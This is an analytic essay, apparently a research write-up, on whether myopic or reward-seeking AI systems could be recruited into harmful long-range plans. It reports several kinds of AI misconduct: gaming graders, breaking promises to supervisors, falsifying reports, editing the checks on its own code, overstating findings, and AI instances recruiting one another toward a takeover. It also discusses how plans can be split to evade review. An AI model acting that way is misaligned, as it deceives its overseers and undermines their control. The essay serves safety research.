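In this kind of training, the long-range aims come from whoever sets the approval, and the system is equally myopic whatever those aims are. Suppose the third step of the example plan brings in 100 but also causes harm of 1,000 ten rounds later. With γ at 0.9, the harm counts for about 349. An overseer who foresees the harm and cares about it will score the third step at about 100 − 349 = −249 and waiting at 0, since there is nothing good left to wait for, so the myopic system stops there. If the overseer doesn't foresee the harm, the scores are the same as in the table and the system completes the plan. It also completes the plan for a hostile overseer who foresees the harm and doesn't mind it.

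MONA's main attraction is that an honest overseer can sometimes prevent harm without foreseeing it. Filan questioned how far this goes, asking why trivial tests in the programming environment didn't score as well as thorough ones when both were equally correct. Lindner replied that the language model marking the tests probably favored thorough ones, although the team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. He expects people to score work similarly, because the groundwork for a hack usually looks odd and will tend to get a lower score than ordinary work. A recruiter who sets the scores can instead give that groundwork the highest score.

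Such a recruiter might not need to understand the plan. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made a decision from the summary. The hack returned, as the model learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to use nationality. *MONA* treats this as a reason not to base approval on outcomes. A recruiter could use the same method deliberately, running trials and rewarding whatever led to the desired result. But this only works for plans that can be rehearsed or simulated many times, which rules out many ten-year plans.

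Controlling a system's score doesn't guarantee control of its behaviour, either. In one loan experiment with ordinary training, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it, but the model kept hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. A reward can't reinforce an action that the system never tries, and the researchers suspect that the model's existing strong tendency not to mention nationality affected what it tried during training.

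Training a system with approval is also different from offering it approval afterwards. A system trained with MONA might keep the habits it has learned without caring what anyone thinks of its next action, so a recruiter might have to retrain it to steer it towards a new plan. A reward-seeker would be easier to redirect, provided it believed that the recruiter's scores counted, but that depends on who controls the score in practice.

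The recruiter and the overseer can be different people. *MONA* considers an overseer who gets help from a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. In the loan environment, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without explaining why. The overseer would then approve the summary and unknowingly reward the hack. A recruiter who supplied the predictions could do the same on purpose, and so direct the system through an honest overseer.

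## Dividing a plan into short tasks

A company that wants to open a mine can ask one AI system to survey the land, another to draft a permit application and a third to compare lorry prices. It doesn't have to score each step by how much it improves the plan's chances of success, because each system earns its usual reward for doing an ordinary job well. Only the company needs to think as far ahead as selling the ore.

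The system gives up nothing in the short term by complying, because the requested act is its ordinary task. But the planning is no easier, because the company still has to know which tasks it needs, in what order, and whether the results fit together.

### What the planner does and what the workers see

Many AI systems now divide work this way. One program, the orchestrator, splits a task into pieces and starts separate sessions, called sub-agents, to do them. The orchestrator is often a language model too.

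*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes such a system for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The orchestrator chooses each sub-agent's role, instructions, background notes, files and underlying model. The sub-agent works only from these and can't see the orchestrator's conversation. The notes may include a memo from an earlier sub-agent, so the new one can build on that work without seeing the rest of the project.

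The orchestrator may not see everything either. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a framework for personal AI assistants, the orchestrator gets each sub-agent's result but not the reasoning behind it. This leaves it more room to keep track of the overall task. But if a sub-agent noticed something odd and left it out of the result, the orchestrator wouldn't see it.

Someone or something also has to combine the results of the short tasks. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) gives each subtask its own orchestrator, which sends out workers, reads their reports, and decides whether to send more, wait or finish. If a report contains a disputed claim, the orchestrator can order a check. It then combines the reports into one result and marks the subtask as resolved or unresolved. Each orchestrator also receives the original task and summaries of the earlier results it needs. So a planner can divide a plan without keeping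 it secret, and can choose how much to reveal.

### Not knowing and not caring

A myopic system might knowingly work on a harmful plan because it gives no weight to what happens later. It might also work on one because it doesn't know what its task is for, but that ignorance has nothing to do with myopia.

One way to separate them is to replace the myopic system with a far-sighted one that cares about people, and give it the same information. In the earlier example, someone who wants to control a company's payment system in three years asks a session to revise the list of who may approve transfers. The caring system also revises the list if the request looks routine. It refuses if the request explains the plan, whereas the myopic system has no reason of its own to refuse.

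| Worker | Purpose hidden | Purpose known |
|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted, cares about the harm | Does the task | Refuses |
| Far-sighted, indifferent to the harm | Does the task | Does the task |
| Myopic | Does the task | Does the task |

A plan's purpose can be concealed from people as well. Anthropic's report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. Most of its thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

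Dividing the work can also change a system's behavior without changing its horizon. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams built from the same model on twelve tasks that set business goals against ethics. In ten tasks, the agents wrote a consultancy proposal for a client, in situations based on conduct that US federal agencies had taken action against. In the other two, they wrote software, such as a news recommender that could gain views by promoting misinformation.

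On average, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale, and human raters also found a gap in a sample of 74 proposals. The researchers attribute the gap to agents working on narrow problems losing sight of limits that applied to the whole project, and to well-behaved agents failing to correct the others. They don't claim that every model shows this gap. Because each comparison used the same model for the team and the single agent, a short horizon in the model can't explain the difference.

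Much of the worry about divided plans therefore applies to any AI system, but myopia does make it worse. Suppose a plan has forty tasks, and each has a 5% chance of revealing its purpose to the system doing it. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one system finds out is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. A caring system that found out could refuse and warn someone. A myopic system would gain nothing by doing so, unless a refusal or warning earned it a reward in time. (Forty copies of one model may all miss the same clues, in which case the chance of discovery is lower.)

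A system that cares about long-term consequences might also ask what a suspicious task is for, while a myopic one has no reason to ask unless the answer would help it do the task. A planner who knows that the workers don't care about those consequences can tell them the whole plan, which helps when the plan is hard to divide into separate tasks.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the best-known real case. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

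People chose the targets. The group's software then used Claude to divide each attack into technical tasks and to carry them out in separate sessions. The software tracked progress, moved the attack from one phase to the next, and combined the results. According to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators had misled Claude about what the work was for.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people supplied 10 to 20% of the total effort. People decided what the campaign was for and how far it went. They stepped in at a few points to decide whether to move from studying a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen login details to go further into a network, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and an operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

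Claude also hindered the operators by often overstating its findings and sometimes making things up. It claimed to have login details that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic regards as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The campaign's sustained activity also eventually triggered detection.

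GTG-1002 is good evidence that a determined group can get a long chain of work done through sessions that are each shown only a small part of it, but it is weak evidence about myopia. The group gave Claude a false account of the purpose, and nothing in Anthropic's report suggests that Claude understood the later harm and gave it no weight. A far-sighted and well-meaning system might have done the same work. Anthropic could also see only the part of the operation that ran on its own models.

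### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones, but it found that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every kind of attacker it investigated.

GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group that targeted about fifty organisations, for example, used a lead AI agent to divide up the work among many sub-agents running at once. The group saved its target lists and standing instructions in files, so a new session could take over where the last one had stopped, and no single session needed a long horizon or a long memory.

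A group in Yemen that Anthropic calls GTG-87001 was developing guided weapons. It had one Claude session write code, another do research and a third review the code. It divided the work this way so that no single session showed the full aim. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

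In these cases the workers mostly didn't know the overall plan. GTG-15001, a network of dating apps run by a studio in China, comes closer to a case of knowing and not caring. The studio claimed that its users were talking to real people, but over two weeks in April 2026 Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI characters in conversation with at least 25,000 people. The studio used models from several companies for different jobs, and a model couldn't detect the deception or the money-making from a single conversation. Even so, in a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning, including harm to users who had mentioned serious illness or acute distress, but stayed in character.

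A short horizon doesn't explain that behaviour very well, since the distress was in the conversation. Claude may have prioritized its role-play instructions. None of the cases shows an AI system that understood a long-range plan and helped because the harm would come later. Anthropic reports that people in the cyber operations also kept control of what mattered most to them, such as choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from what they found.

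### Plans that are hard to divide

Some plans are hard to divide into separate tasks. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu et al., 2026) represents a piece of work as a network of steps, with a link wherever a later step needs information from an earlier one. The best place to divide the work is at a "bridge", a link whose removal would split the network in two, because the two agents then need to share information only across that link. For example, whoever surveys the site of a mine might only need to pass a map to whoever applies for the permit. A large computer program is harder to divide because one decision can affect dozens of files.

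They compared single agents with teams of up to four on several sets of tasks. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single agent solved 76.7% of a set of command-line tasks, while three existing methods of dividing the work solved 67.5% to 71.5%. On a set of everyday assistant tasks, the single agent scored 53.6 and the three methods scored 52.7 to 65.9. The researchers' own method, which divides work only at predicted bridges, did slightly worse than the single agent on the command-line tasks (75.5%) but much better on the everyday ones (71.8). Adding more agents, or letting sub-agents start their own, didn't reliably help.

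The planner has to predict the bridges before or during the work, because the true links become clear only at the end. Secrecy makes this harder. In the researchers' method, agents look up one another's results when they need them, but a planner who is hiding the purpose has to withhold some of the information needed to combine those results. Myopic workers would be most useful to a recruiter here. If they know the plan and don't care, the recruiter can give all the tightly linked work to one system and explain everything it needs to know.

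Some goals are also hard to express as short tasks. Suppose someone wants to gain influence over a ministry for ten years without attracting attention. They can ask for a letter or a briefing, but whether they attract attention depends on all the letters and briefings together. A worker can be expected to meet only the requirements it receives, so the planner has to turn this goal into instructions for each piece. Shen and colleagues' teams lost sight of ethical limits that also applied to the whole project, and a recruiter's own requirements could get lost in the same way. Dividing the work is easier when success can be tested immediately, such as by checking whether a program runs, than when it depends on an official still trusting the planner in five years.

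Errors accumulate as well. If a plan has thirty tasks, each done correctly 95% of the time, and any error ruins it, the plan succeeds about 21% of the time. If a reviewer catches nine errors in ten, never rejects good work and has every rejected task redone, the chance of success rises to about 85%. But the planner then needs a reviewer who can recognise errors in every kind of task.

Planners don't necessarily need much technical skill. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) gave risk scores to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The user's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). GTG-1002 had the maximum score of 100 but used 30 attack techniques, and dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many. It stood out for how it linked the techniques together.

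Software can take over some of this planning too. *AOrchestra* (2026) describes an orchestrator that can learn from experience how to divide tasks and what information to give each sub-agent. But someone with a ten-year plan, or software learning to make such plans, gets much less feedback than an attacker who can find out within hours whether a stolen password works.

### Refusal rules that don't depend on the horizon

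One reply to the recruitment argument is that developers can train a system to refuse certain acts, whatever the reward. If the training works, the system rules out those acts before it compares rewards. Developers can also train it to refuse tasks because of their purpose, for example any task that it has good reason to think is part of a serious crime. A myopic system could follow this rule without caring about crime, just as the system with the goal "do not press the button" leaves the button alone without caring about the next episode.

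Such a rule does much less about a system that doesn't know about the plan it is serving than about one that knows and doesn't care. Anthropic's 2026 report describes an Iranian group, GTG-30006, that wanted to build surveillance tools. Claude refused nine out of ten of the group's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the group broke the work into smaller pieces over later sessions.

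Developers could widen the rules to cover ordinary-looking pieces, but they would then block a lot of honest work. Another group, GTG-27006, used Claude to request price quotes and search for suppliers, as businesses do all the time, to obtain goods for customers in the Russian government and defence industry. Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion about research on toxins, which can lead to medicines or weapons. It says that a request filter that can't reliably identify the user's intent can't allow all the benefits and prevent all the harm.

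A refusal also has to stop the whole project, not just one worker's part in it. In the consultancy experiment, when some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on without them. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about 22% of the difference in ethics scores. When Shen and colleagues left out all the refusals, single agents still scored 2.27 points higher.

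### Reviewing a whole body of work

Another reply is to look at all the tasks together. Osogami (2025) argues in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that a sequence of thousands of actions can be dangerous even when each action is harmless, so regulators should judge sequences. In the simplest version of the proposal, if sequences of up to T − 1 actions are known to have very low risk, an agent may take T actions in a row without human involvement. The limit can then rise as experience accumulates.

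Dividing a plan could defeat such a limit. If each run may have up to 100 actions, a plan with 4,000 actions can be split into 40 runs. Osogami points out that it's hard to say what counts as one run when agents work in parallel or reuse stored results. He raises this as an objection to limits on computation, but it also applies to limits on the number of actions. A reviewer therefore needs some way to connect the runs, such as a shared account, a shared file or a common target.

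Reviewers who can make those connections may see a purpose that none of the workers could see. Anthropic's investigators found that biology conversations that looked harmless individually could show clear warning signs when read together. The company now blocks some prohibited requests individually, and Guru and colleagues report that it is also developing ways to detect automated activity that runs over many steps.

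But a company can review only the use of its own models. The dating-app studio divided its work among several companies' models, and the weapons group in Yemen had already built simulation tools that ran without Claude. Review can also come too late. GTG-1002 had broken into several organisations before Anthropic stopped it, and one banned biology platform regained access within days.

Even a complete record may not reveal the purpose. In the payment-system example, an honest upgrade could involve the same tasks, including a revised list of approvers. A reviewer would have to find out who the new approvers were and why someone had chosen them.

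Adding a reviewer to a team of agents isn't enough by itself, either. Shen and colleagues tried simple forms of review, and the teams still behaved less ethically than single agents. A reviewer who checks one piece at a time sees little more of the overall plan than the worker who produced it.

A myopic system could do the reviewing. If it earns an immediate reward for finding signs of a harmful plan in a year's records, the review is another short task, and the system can do it without any preference about whether the plan succeeds. But whoever controls that reward could also give it for finding nothing.

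## Who is able to pay the system

A model's reward comes from a training program, which uses it to adjust the model's weights, the stored values that determine its behaviour. This process usually stops once developers release the model. A stranger who then types "I'll give you 50 points if you help" doesn't change the weights or add to any score, unlike the recruiter in the examples so far, who gives the reward directly.

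Paying a deployed model must therefore mean something else, which could be training it further, stating in the prompt what counts as success, or doing anything that makes the system believe someone is scoring it.

| Form of payment | Who controls it | What a stranger can do |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Whoever holds the weights and can run the training | Train an openly released model, or leave feedback on a closed one |
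| A success criterion in the prompt | Whoever writes the prompt or other text the system reads | State a criterion and hope that the system adopts it |
| A belief that someone is scoring it | Mainly the developers, through training | Claim to be a grader |

Some systems won't respond to any of these offers. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without getting reward. For example, such an agent would take the reward for eating pizza over the pizza itself. An outsider couldn't recruit an agent that prefers the pizza by offering it reward.

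### Training the system again

Only further training delivers reward in the original sense. If the developer keeps the weights private, a stranger would have to steal them or infiltrate the company to train the model. But anyone can download and train an open-weight model.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. One was meant to please the user, one OpenAI's leadership, and one the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work. For each version, they told the model to act for the chosen party and kept the runs in which its final action matched that party's wishes. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing the party looked like its own aim, and trained it on the results. The version meant to please users was the weakest. The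 researchers think this was partly because the model already tended to rank OpenAI's policies above users' requests.

A recruiter who has a model's weights can largely choose whom it serves. But such a recruiter doesn't need the model to be myopic, because the same access would let them train a far-sighted model to help.

Developers may also keep training a model on its everyday work. Redwood Research thinks they will be tempted to, because they will notice sloppy or subversive behaviour and want to train it away. A reward-seeker would then have a real reward to pursue while deployed. If the scoring included users' ratings, a stranger could supply a little of that reward by leaving a good rating, but the developers would still decide how much the rating counted.

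### Stating what counts as success

Anyone who writes a prompt can tell the system what success means, which is how people normally use these systems. The GTG-1002 hackers, for instance, misled Claude about the job and offered it no reward. A stranger who can't write the prompt might still put text where the system will read it, such as a web page or shared file.

Telling a model what a grader rewards sometimes changes what the model does. In one test, Højmark and colleagues asked a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for a random odd number, and it answered 4 when an apparently stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even numbers. In another, the model added irrelevant code because a file in its workspace showed that the grader checked for it. On tests designed to reveal this kind of behaviour, two versions of o3 acted on the grader's criteria in 39% to 42% of runs.

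But a stated preference can also make a model suspicious. One model concluded that the grader's preference was a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. GPT-5.5 decided that the contrast between grader and user was a test, and wrote its code in the user's style. The researchers hand-picked these examples, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), the user opens a request by claiming to be one of the assistant's graders, much as a stranger might. A second model reads the assistant's private reasoning and records whether the assistant mentions the claim, gives the grader or the score as a reason to answer, or suspects a trick. The reasoning matters because an assistant that complies might have answered without the claim. A recruiter needs the assistant to treat the claim as a reason to answer without becoming suspicious.

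Telling a model that it is being evaluated can also affect its output without gaining its cooperation. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026), language models used a more varied vocabulary when prompts described active evaluation by others than when prompts said that nobody was monitoring them. This is a much smaller change in behavior than abandoning a task for a stranger.

Promising a model something it likes may not help either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) examined whether the consequences promised for success affected the quality of models' work. Three judges compared pairs of finished pieces without knowing which consequence had been promised for each. The study reports a gap between what models prefer and how they behave, so a recruiter who learns what a model prefers may still not know how to motivate it.

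### Believing that someone is keeping score

It isn't clear what a reward-seeker would do after training stops. Redwood Research suggests it might act as though it could still be in training, or fall back on its other motives.

If it does allow for the possibility of a score, the size of the offer needed to recruit it depends on whose scoring it believes in. The system that gives up 2 points by leaving its ordinary task expects to lose 1 point by switching if it thinks there is a 50% chance that its developers will score the conversation. A stranger whose offer it considers 10% likely to be genuine would then have to offer more than 10 points. If the system came to think that the developers had only a 2% chance of scoring the conversation, just over 0.4 points would be enough. Convincing a system that its developers aren't keeping score could therefore help a recruiter as much as making a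 larger offer.

The most direct evidence about such beliefs comes from experiments published in July 2026 by Højmark and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure it, they changed that belief through training and checked whether the behaviour changed too. They did not simply state the new belief in a prompt because the model might have disbelieved it or suspected a test.

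The researchers generated thousands of documents, including news articles, academic papers and internal memos, that described an invented world. In one version, OpenAI's grader preferred a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, and users preferred explicit loops. In the other, the preferences were reversed. The documents described what each party wanted but never how AI models behaved, so that the model couldn't just copy an example. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each version and compared the code the two copies wrote:

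grader gap = share of compact code when the grader wants it and users don't − share when users want it and the grader doesn't

If the copies used compact code 90% and 20% of the time, the gap would be 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative for a model that favoured users.

Without the opposing preferences, a model might assume that users shared the grader's taste. In early trials without these preferences, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required compact code, concluded that the leadership must agree, and wrote compact code.

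The main experiment used four versions of o3, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The researchers set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law on three matters of coding style. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training against all three opponents. Gaps that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The growth was uneven across tasks. It was clear on short programming problems, for example, but smaller and less certain on a set of longer exercises.

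A further experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when those preferences were reversed. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The researchers found a similar pattern in a test where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

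They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the files that tested their code. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on list-building style rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents didn't mention this kind of cheating, so the training seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general.

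These results support part of the recruitment argument, because the models often sided with whoever they believed graded them, even against the company that made them. But the grader in the documents was always OpenAI's own, so the experiments don't show that a model would side with a grader it knew to be an outsider.

The researchers also had access that a stranger lacks. They trained each copy on roughly 9,200 documents, with no ordinary text mixed in. A stranger could publish similar documents and hope that developers collected them as training data, but the documents might have little effect among everything else developers collect.

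The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. The tested versions also hadn't had the usual pre-release safety training, and training on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues checked several other explanations for the growing gap, such as later versions being better at absorbing the documents, and found none that accounted for it.

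The experiments also can't show whether a model wants a good score for its own sake or for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to its aims. This matters to a recruiter because a model with a hidden long-term aim isn't myopic and might reject an offer that a reward-seeker would take.

Training that rewards cheating might make a model more useful to malicious strangers in another way. Højmark and colleagues cite a November 2025 Anthropic study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, among the evidence that training models to cheat openly makes them behave worse on unfamiliar prompts. A model that behaved badly in general might help a stranger, but not necessarily for a reward. To find out whether reward was the reason, an experimenter would have to vary the reward offered and see whether the amount of help changed.

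### Promises to pay later

A recruiter who can't reward the system now could promise to do so later. Suppose a stranger offers a system 50 points, to arrive in three years, for an action that would make it give up 2 points. The system thinks there is a 10% chance that the offer is genuine. If it counts only the next hour's rewards, it values the offer at 0. If it wants its present action rewarded, whenever the reward comes, it values the offer at 5 and accepts. A system of this second kind ignores the rewards of its other actions but still counts rewards that come late, so it isn't strictly myopic.

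In training, the reward for an action usually comes soon after it, so wanting a reward soon and wanting one eventually lead to the same behaviour. Redwood Research expects that many reward-seekers won't care about events years away, because only fairly immediate consequences affected their training. But if every reward came quickly, training never penalised a system for caring about later ones.

Someone could fairly easily reward the system years after it acted, by keeping a record of the action, giving it a high score, and training a model on it. Redwood Research suggests that whoever ends up in power would probably spend at least some resources on rewarding past help, because it would take so little. A system that expected this might help a likely winner who had never contacted it, so the recruiter wouldn't need any access to the system when it acted. This is speculation, and Redwood Research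 calls the idea plausible but quite uncertain.

For this to work, the system would have to care about late rewards, guess who was likely to win, and work out what they would have wanted. It would also have to expect the winner to reward it, which may be the weakest point. By then the system would already have helped, so even if rewarding it were easy, the winner would gain nothing by doing so, except perhaps a reputation among other AI systems for keeping promises.

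The developers could offer later rewards too. Suppose a system thinks there is a 95% chance that its developers will stay in control and a 5% chance that an outsider will take over. If each would award 100 points for opposite actions, the expected reward is 95 points for supporting the developers and 5 for supporting the outsider. The outsider would have to offer more than 1,900 points to win the system's support. If scores are capped at 100, that is impossible, and the system supports whichever side it thinks is more likely to end up in control. Without a cap, the two sides could keep outbidding each other, because awarding more points takes almost no effort.

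The system's loyalty could therefore depend heavily on who it predicts will be in charge. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares a reward-motivated system to a hungry dog, which is much less inclined to help its trainer if it can find food elsewhere.

### Systems that are unsure where they are

Even a fully myopic system might act for a distant payer if it is unsure of its situation. Xu and Hubinger's system did not press a button because it might already have been past the thousandth step, when a penalty applied. A recruiter could try to exploit a system's similar doubts about whether it is in a simulation.

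Suppose that refusing to help earns the system 2 points more than helping in the real world, but that helping earns 1,000 points more in a simulation run by the recruiter. Helping then has the higher expected reward if the system thinks the chance that it is in the simulation is more than 2 in 1,002, or about 0.2%. In the simulation, the reward would arrive immediately, so a short horizon gives no protection against this kind of influence, which is called anthropic capture.

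*Open Problems with Myopia* gives a related example with two buttons. One ends the game and earns the system 1 point. The other takes 1 point from it and gives 10 to its predecessor in the previous episode. A system that knows it exists would seem to do best by pressing the first button. But it might suspect that its predecessor is simulating it to decide whether it should exist, and press the second button to improve its chances of existing.

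This is also speculative. The recruiter's simulation affects the system's choice only if the system thinks the simulation is likely enough, and other people could run simulations that reward refusal. If the system thought both kinds of simulation were equally likely and offered equal rewards, the incentives would cancel out and the system would refuse.

In the comments on Xu and Hubinger's essay, one commenter called anthropic capture a notable concern. The commenter thought current training encourages systems to ignore it at most weakly, because the simulated and real rewards would probably favour the same actions during training. Another commenter pointed out that making a system certain of its situation isn't enough, since it could be certain that it is in a simulation. Developers would have to give it a fairly specific belief about its origins, and the commenter doubted that anyone could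 yet do this precisely enough.

### Restricting who can pay

Developers could respond by training systems to react only to incentives that the developers themselves provide. For offers made in a prompt, it may help to control where the system looks for them. Redwood Research recommends that developers describe the reward function honestly in a trusted section of the prompt, so that the system learns to believe what it reads there. Strangers can't make a credible offer if they can't write in that section and the system ignores claims about reward elsewhere. However, the system would also believe an intruder who gained access to the section.

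A trusted section doesn't protect against anyone who could reward the system without ever sending it a message. To address this, Redwood Research suggests training copies of a system in situations that look identical but have different reward functions, designed by different people. The developers would deploy only the copy trained on their own rewards. That copy would have learned to act on the developers' incentives even though someone else could have been setting the rewards.

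Developers could also write the restriction into the document that describes how the system should behave, or train the system to follow it in hypothetical cases and staged temptations. They could monitor the system's reasoning for signs that it is thinking about rewards offered by other people, and block the action or train against the reasoning. But training against the reasoning might teach the system to hide it.

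Another option is to make the system more confident that its developers will stay in control. Giving it false beliefs to achieve this could make it worse at strategic work, so Redwood Research would mainly consider this option for systems that monitor others. Developers might also use satiation, which means giving a system most of what it wants in advance.

These proposals are untested, and Redwood Research lists susceptibility to manipulation by adversaries among the topics that need research. The closest evidence comes from Højmark and colleagues, who trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please different parties. In an experiment where the parties preferred opposing coding styles, the version trained to please OpenAI's leadership generally followed the leadership's style over the grader's or users'. So training can affect whose wishes a model puts first.

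But nobody in that experiment offered the model anything to switch sides. The researchers also think their small amount of training probably produced shallow habits rather than deep preferences. The version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four task sets.

The o3 results also show a problem with treating the developers as a single source of reward. When the rewards from OpenAI's grader conflicted with what OpenAI's leadership wanted on honesty, the late version usually did what the grader rewarded. A system that ignored every outside offer could still act against its developers' wishes if their grader rewarded the wrong thing or if an outsider gained control of the grader.

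## AI agents as recruiters

A company may run thousands of copies of one AI model, each with its own task, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research argues in his 2026 essay that one of them could be the recruiter. Unlike an outsider, it can often leave messages and files where other copies will read them, and it might be able to reach the systems that score those copies.

### One ambitious instance

Mallen's argument starts with AI instances that each want only their own reward, so they have no common plan. Then one of them acquires a long-range aim, such as taking control of the company's computers. It can't do this alone, so it promises reward to any instance that helps. The others help, even if they don't share its aim, because the recruiter would control their scores if it won.

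Mallen thinks an AI recruiter's promise of high scores after a takeover would probably be credible as long as the takeover looked feasible, because giving out high scores would take almost no resources. Suppose an instance would lose 2 points by helping, and the recruiter promises it 100 if the takeover succeeds. If the instance cares only about its expected reward, it should accept if it sees more than a 2% chance of getting the 100 points.

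That chance depends partly on how many others join. If the takeover needs a hundred helpers and nobody has signed up, the first instance to hear the offer may put the chance at well under 2% and refuse. The hundredth may put it at 50% and would help for a promise of just over 4 points. The recruiter's hardest task may therefore be convincing the first few that others will follow, much as the seller of exclusive contracts needed customers to expect enough others to sign.

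The reward also has to come soon enough for the instances to value it, so the argument works only if the takeover is quick, the episodes are long, or the instances value late rewards, as some reward-seekers might.

### Where a long-range aim could come from

Mallen suggests several ways an instance could acquire such an aim. It might happen by chance. Someone might give the instance a very ambitious task that seems to require large effects on the world. An instance that has hidden a mistake might need to hide the cover-up too, and so have more and more to lose from discovery. Or a reward-seeker might notice that nobody is scoring it any more, consider what else to pursue, and settle on an unpredictable aim.

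The aim might need to arise only once. If it arises in one session in a million, and the sessions are independent, there is about a 63% chance that it will arise at least once when a company runs a million sessions. Testing a model before release could easily miss something so rare.

Mallen also argues that long-range aims tend to displace short-range ones when instances share memory or messages. An instance that wants something to happen next year has a reason to win over later instances, because they can continue the work. It might leave them notes or write its aim into a shared program. An instance that wants a good score in the next ten minutes has no reason to care what later instances want, so it doesn't try to influence them through shared files.

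Attempts to recruit other instances can fail, though. Suppose that 100 instances have the aim, and that each passes it on to an average of 1.1 others before its session ends. After twenty rounds, about 670 instances have it. If each passes it on to only 0.9 others, about 12 do. The outcome depends on how persuasive the notes are and how many instances read them. Unless the company trains the model on these sessions, every new session also starts with the model's original motives, so each new instance has to be persuaded to adopt the long-range aim.

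Mallen's example of a trait that spread this way is a period when Grok, xAI's chatbot, often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. It illustrates how odd behaviour can spread through text that a model reads, but a model doesn't need a plan to call itself by a strange name.

Continued training could make coordination among a model's instances less or more likely. If developers keep scoring the model on its everyday work, its behaviour is less likely to drift, and a reward-seeking model has less reason to question its goals. But if the score for each action depends on the success of the whole operation, the model may treat months of work as a single episode. Its instances would then share an interest in the operation's success, even if no other agent had recruited them.

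Spreading an aim to other instances is also different from rewarding them for help. A myopic instance may help in return for a few points, but it will stop when it gets a better offer. The instance may not stay myopic, though. If it adopts the recruiter's aim as its own, the recruiter doesn't have to keep rewarding it. Mallen considers the spread of ambitious aims the most plausible way for AI systems working inside a company to cause a catastrophe directly, though he describes all the current routes as implausible and his analysis as speculative.

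### Why other instances might report the recruiter

An instance that cares only about its own reward gains nothing from another instance's success. Redwood Research uses the term "terminal allies" for the actions that work towards the same goal as the current action whatever the circumstances. A reward-seeker's terminal allies are at most the other actions in its own episode, so two copies of a model can have identical weights but different aims.

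Such an instance would report a recruiter for a reward. Suppose it can earn 10 points from its ordinary task, 8 points plus a possible 100 from helping the recruiter, or 15 from doing its task and reporting the recruiter. Helping is then worthwhile only if the instance sees more than a 7% chance of getting the 100 points. If the bonus for reporting is 50 points instead of 5, the chance has to be above 52%. Because small rewards can sway the instance, developers can easily win it back from a recruiter.

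Each offer also risks exposing the recruiter. If it approaches 100 instances and each has a 3% chance of reporting it, the probability that none does is about 5%. That assumes the instances decide independently, but copies of one model often reason alike, so perhaps nearly all of them would report the recruiter, or nearly none.

Joseph Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* also treats systems that seek reward on the episode as less worrying than schemers, which behave well in training to gain power later. Reward-seeking systems have a shorter-term and less ambitious aim, and they have no reason of their own to sabotage safety work if the benefits of doing so would come only after the episode. Carlsmith considers whether schemers with different values might cooperate against humans, since each could hope for a share of the power afterwards. That hope would not keep a myopic system loyal.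 It would join only if one of the schemers gave it something it valued, and it would have the same reason to leave if someone else offered more.

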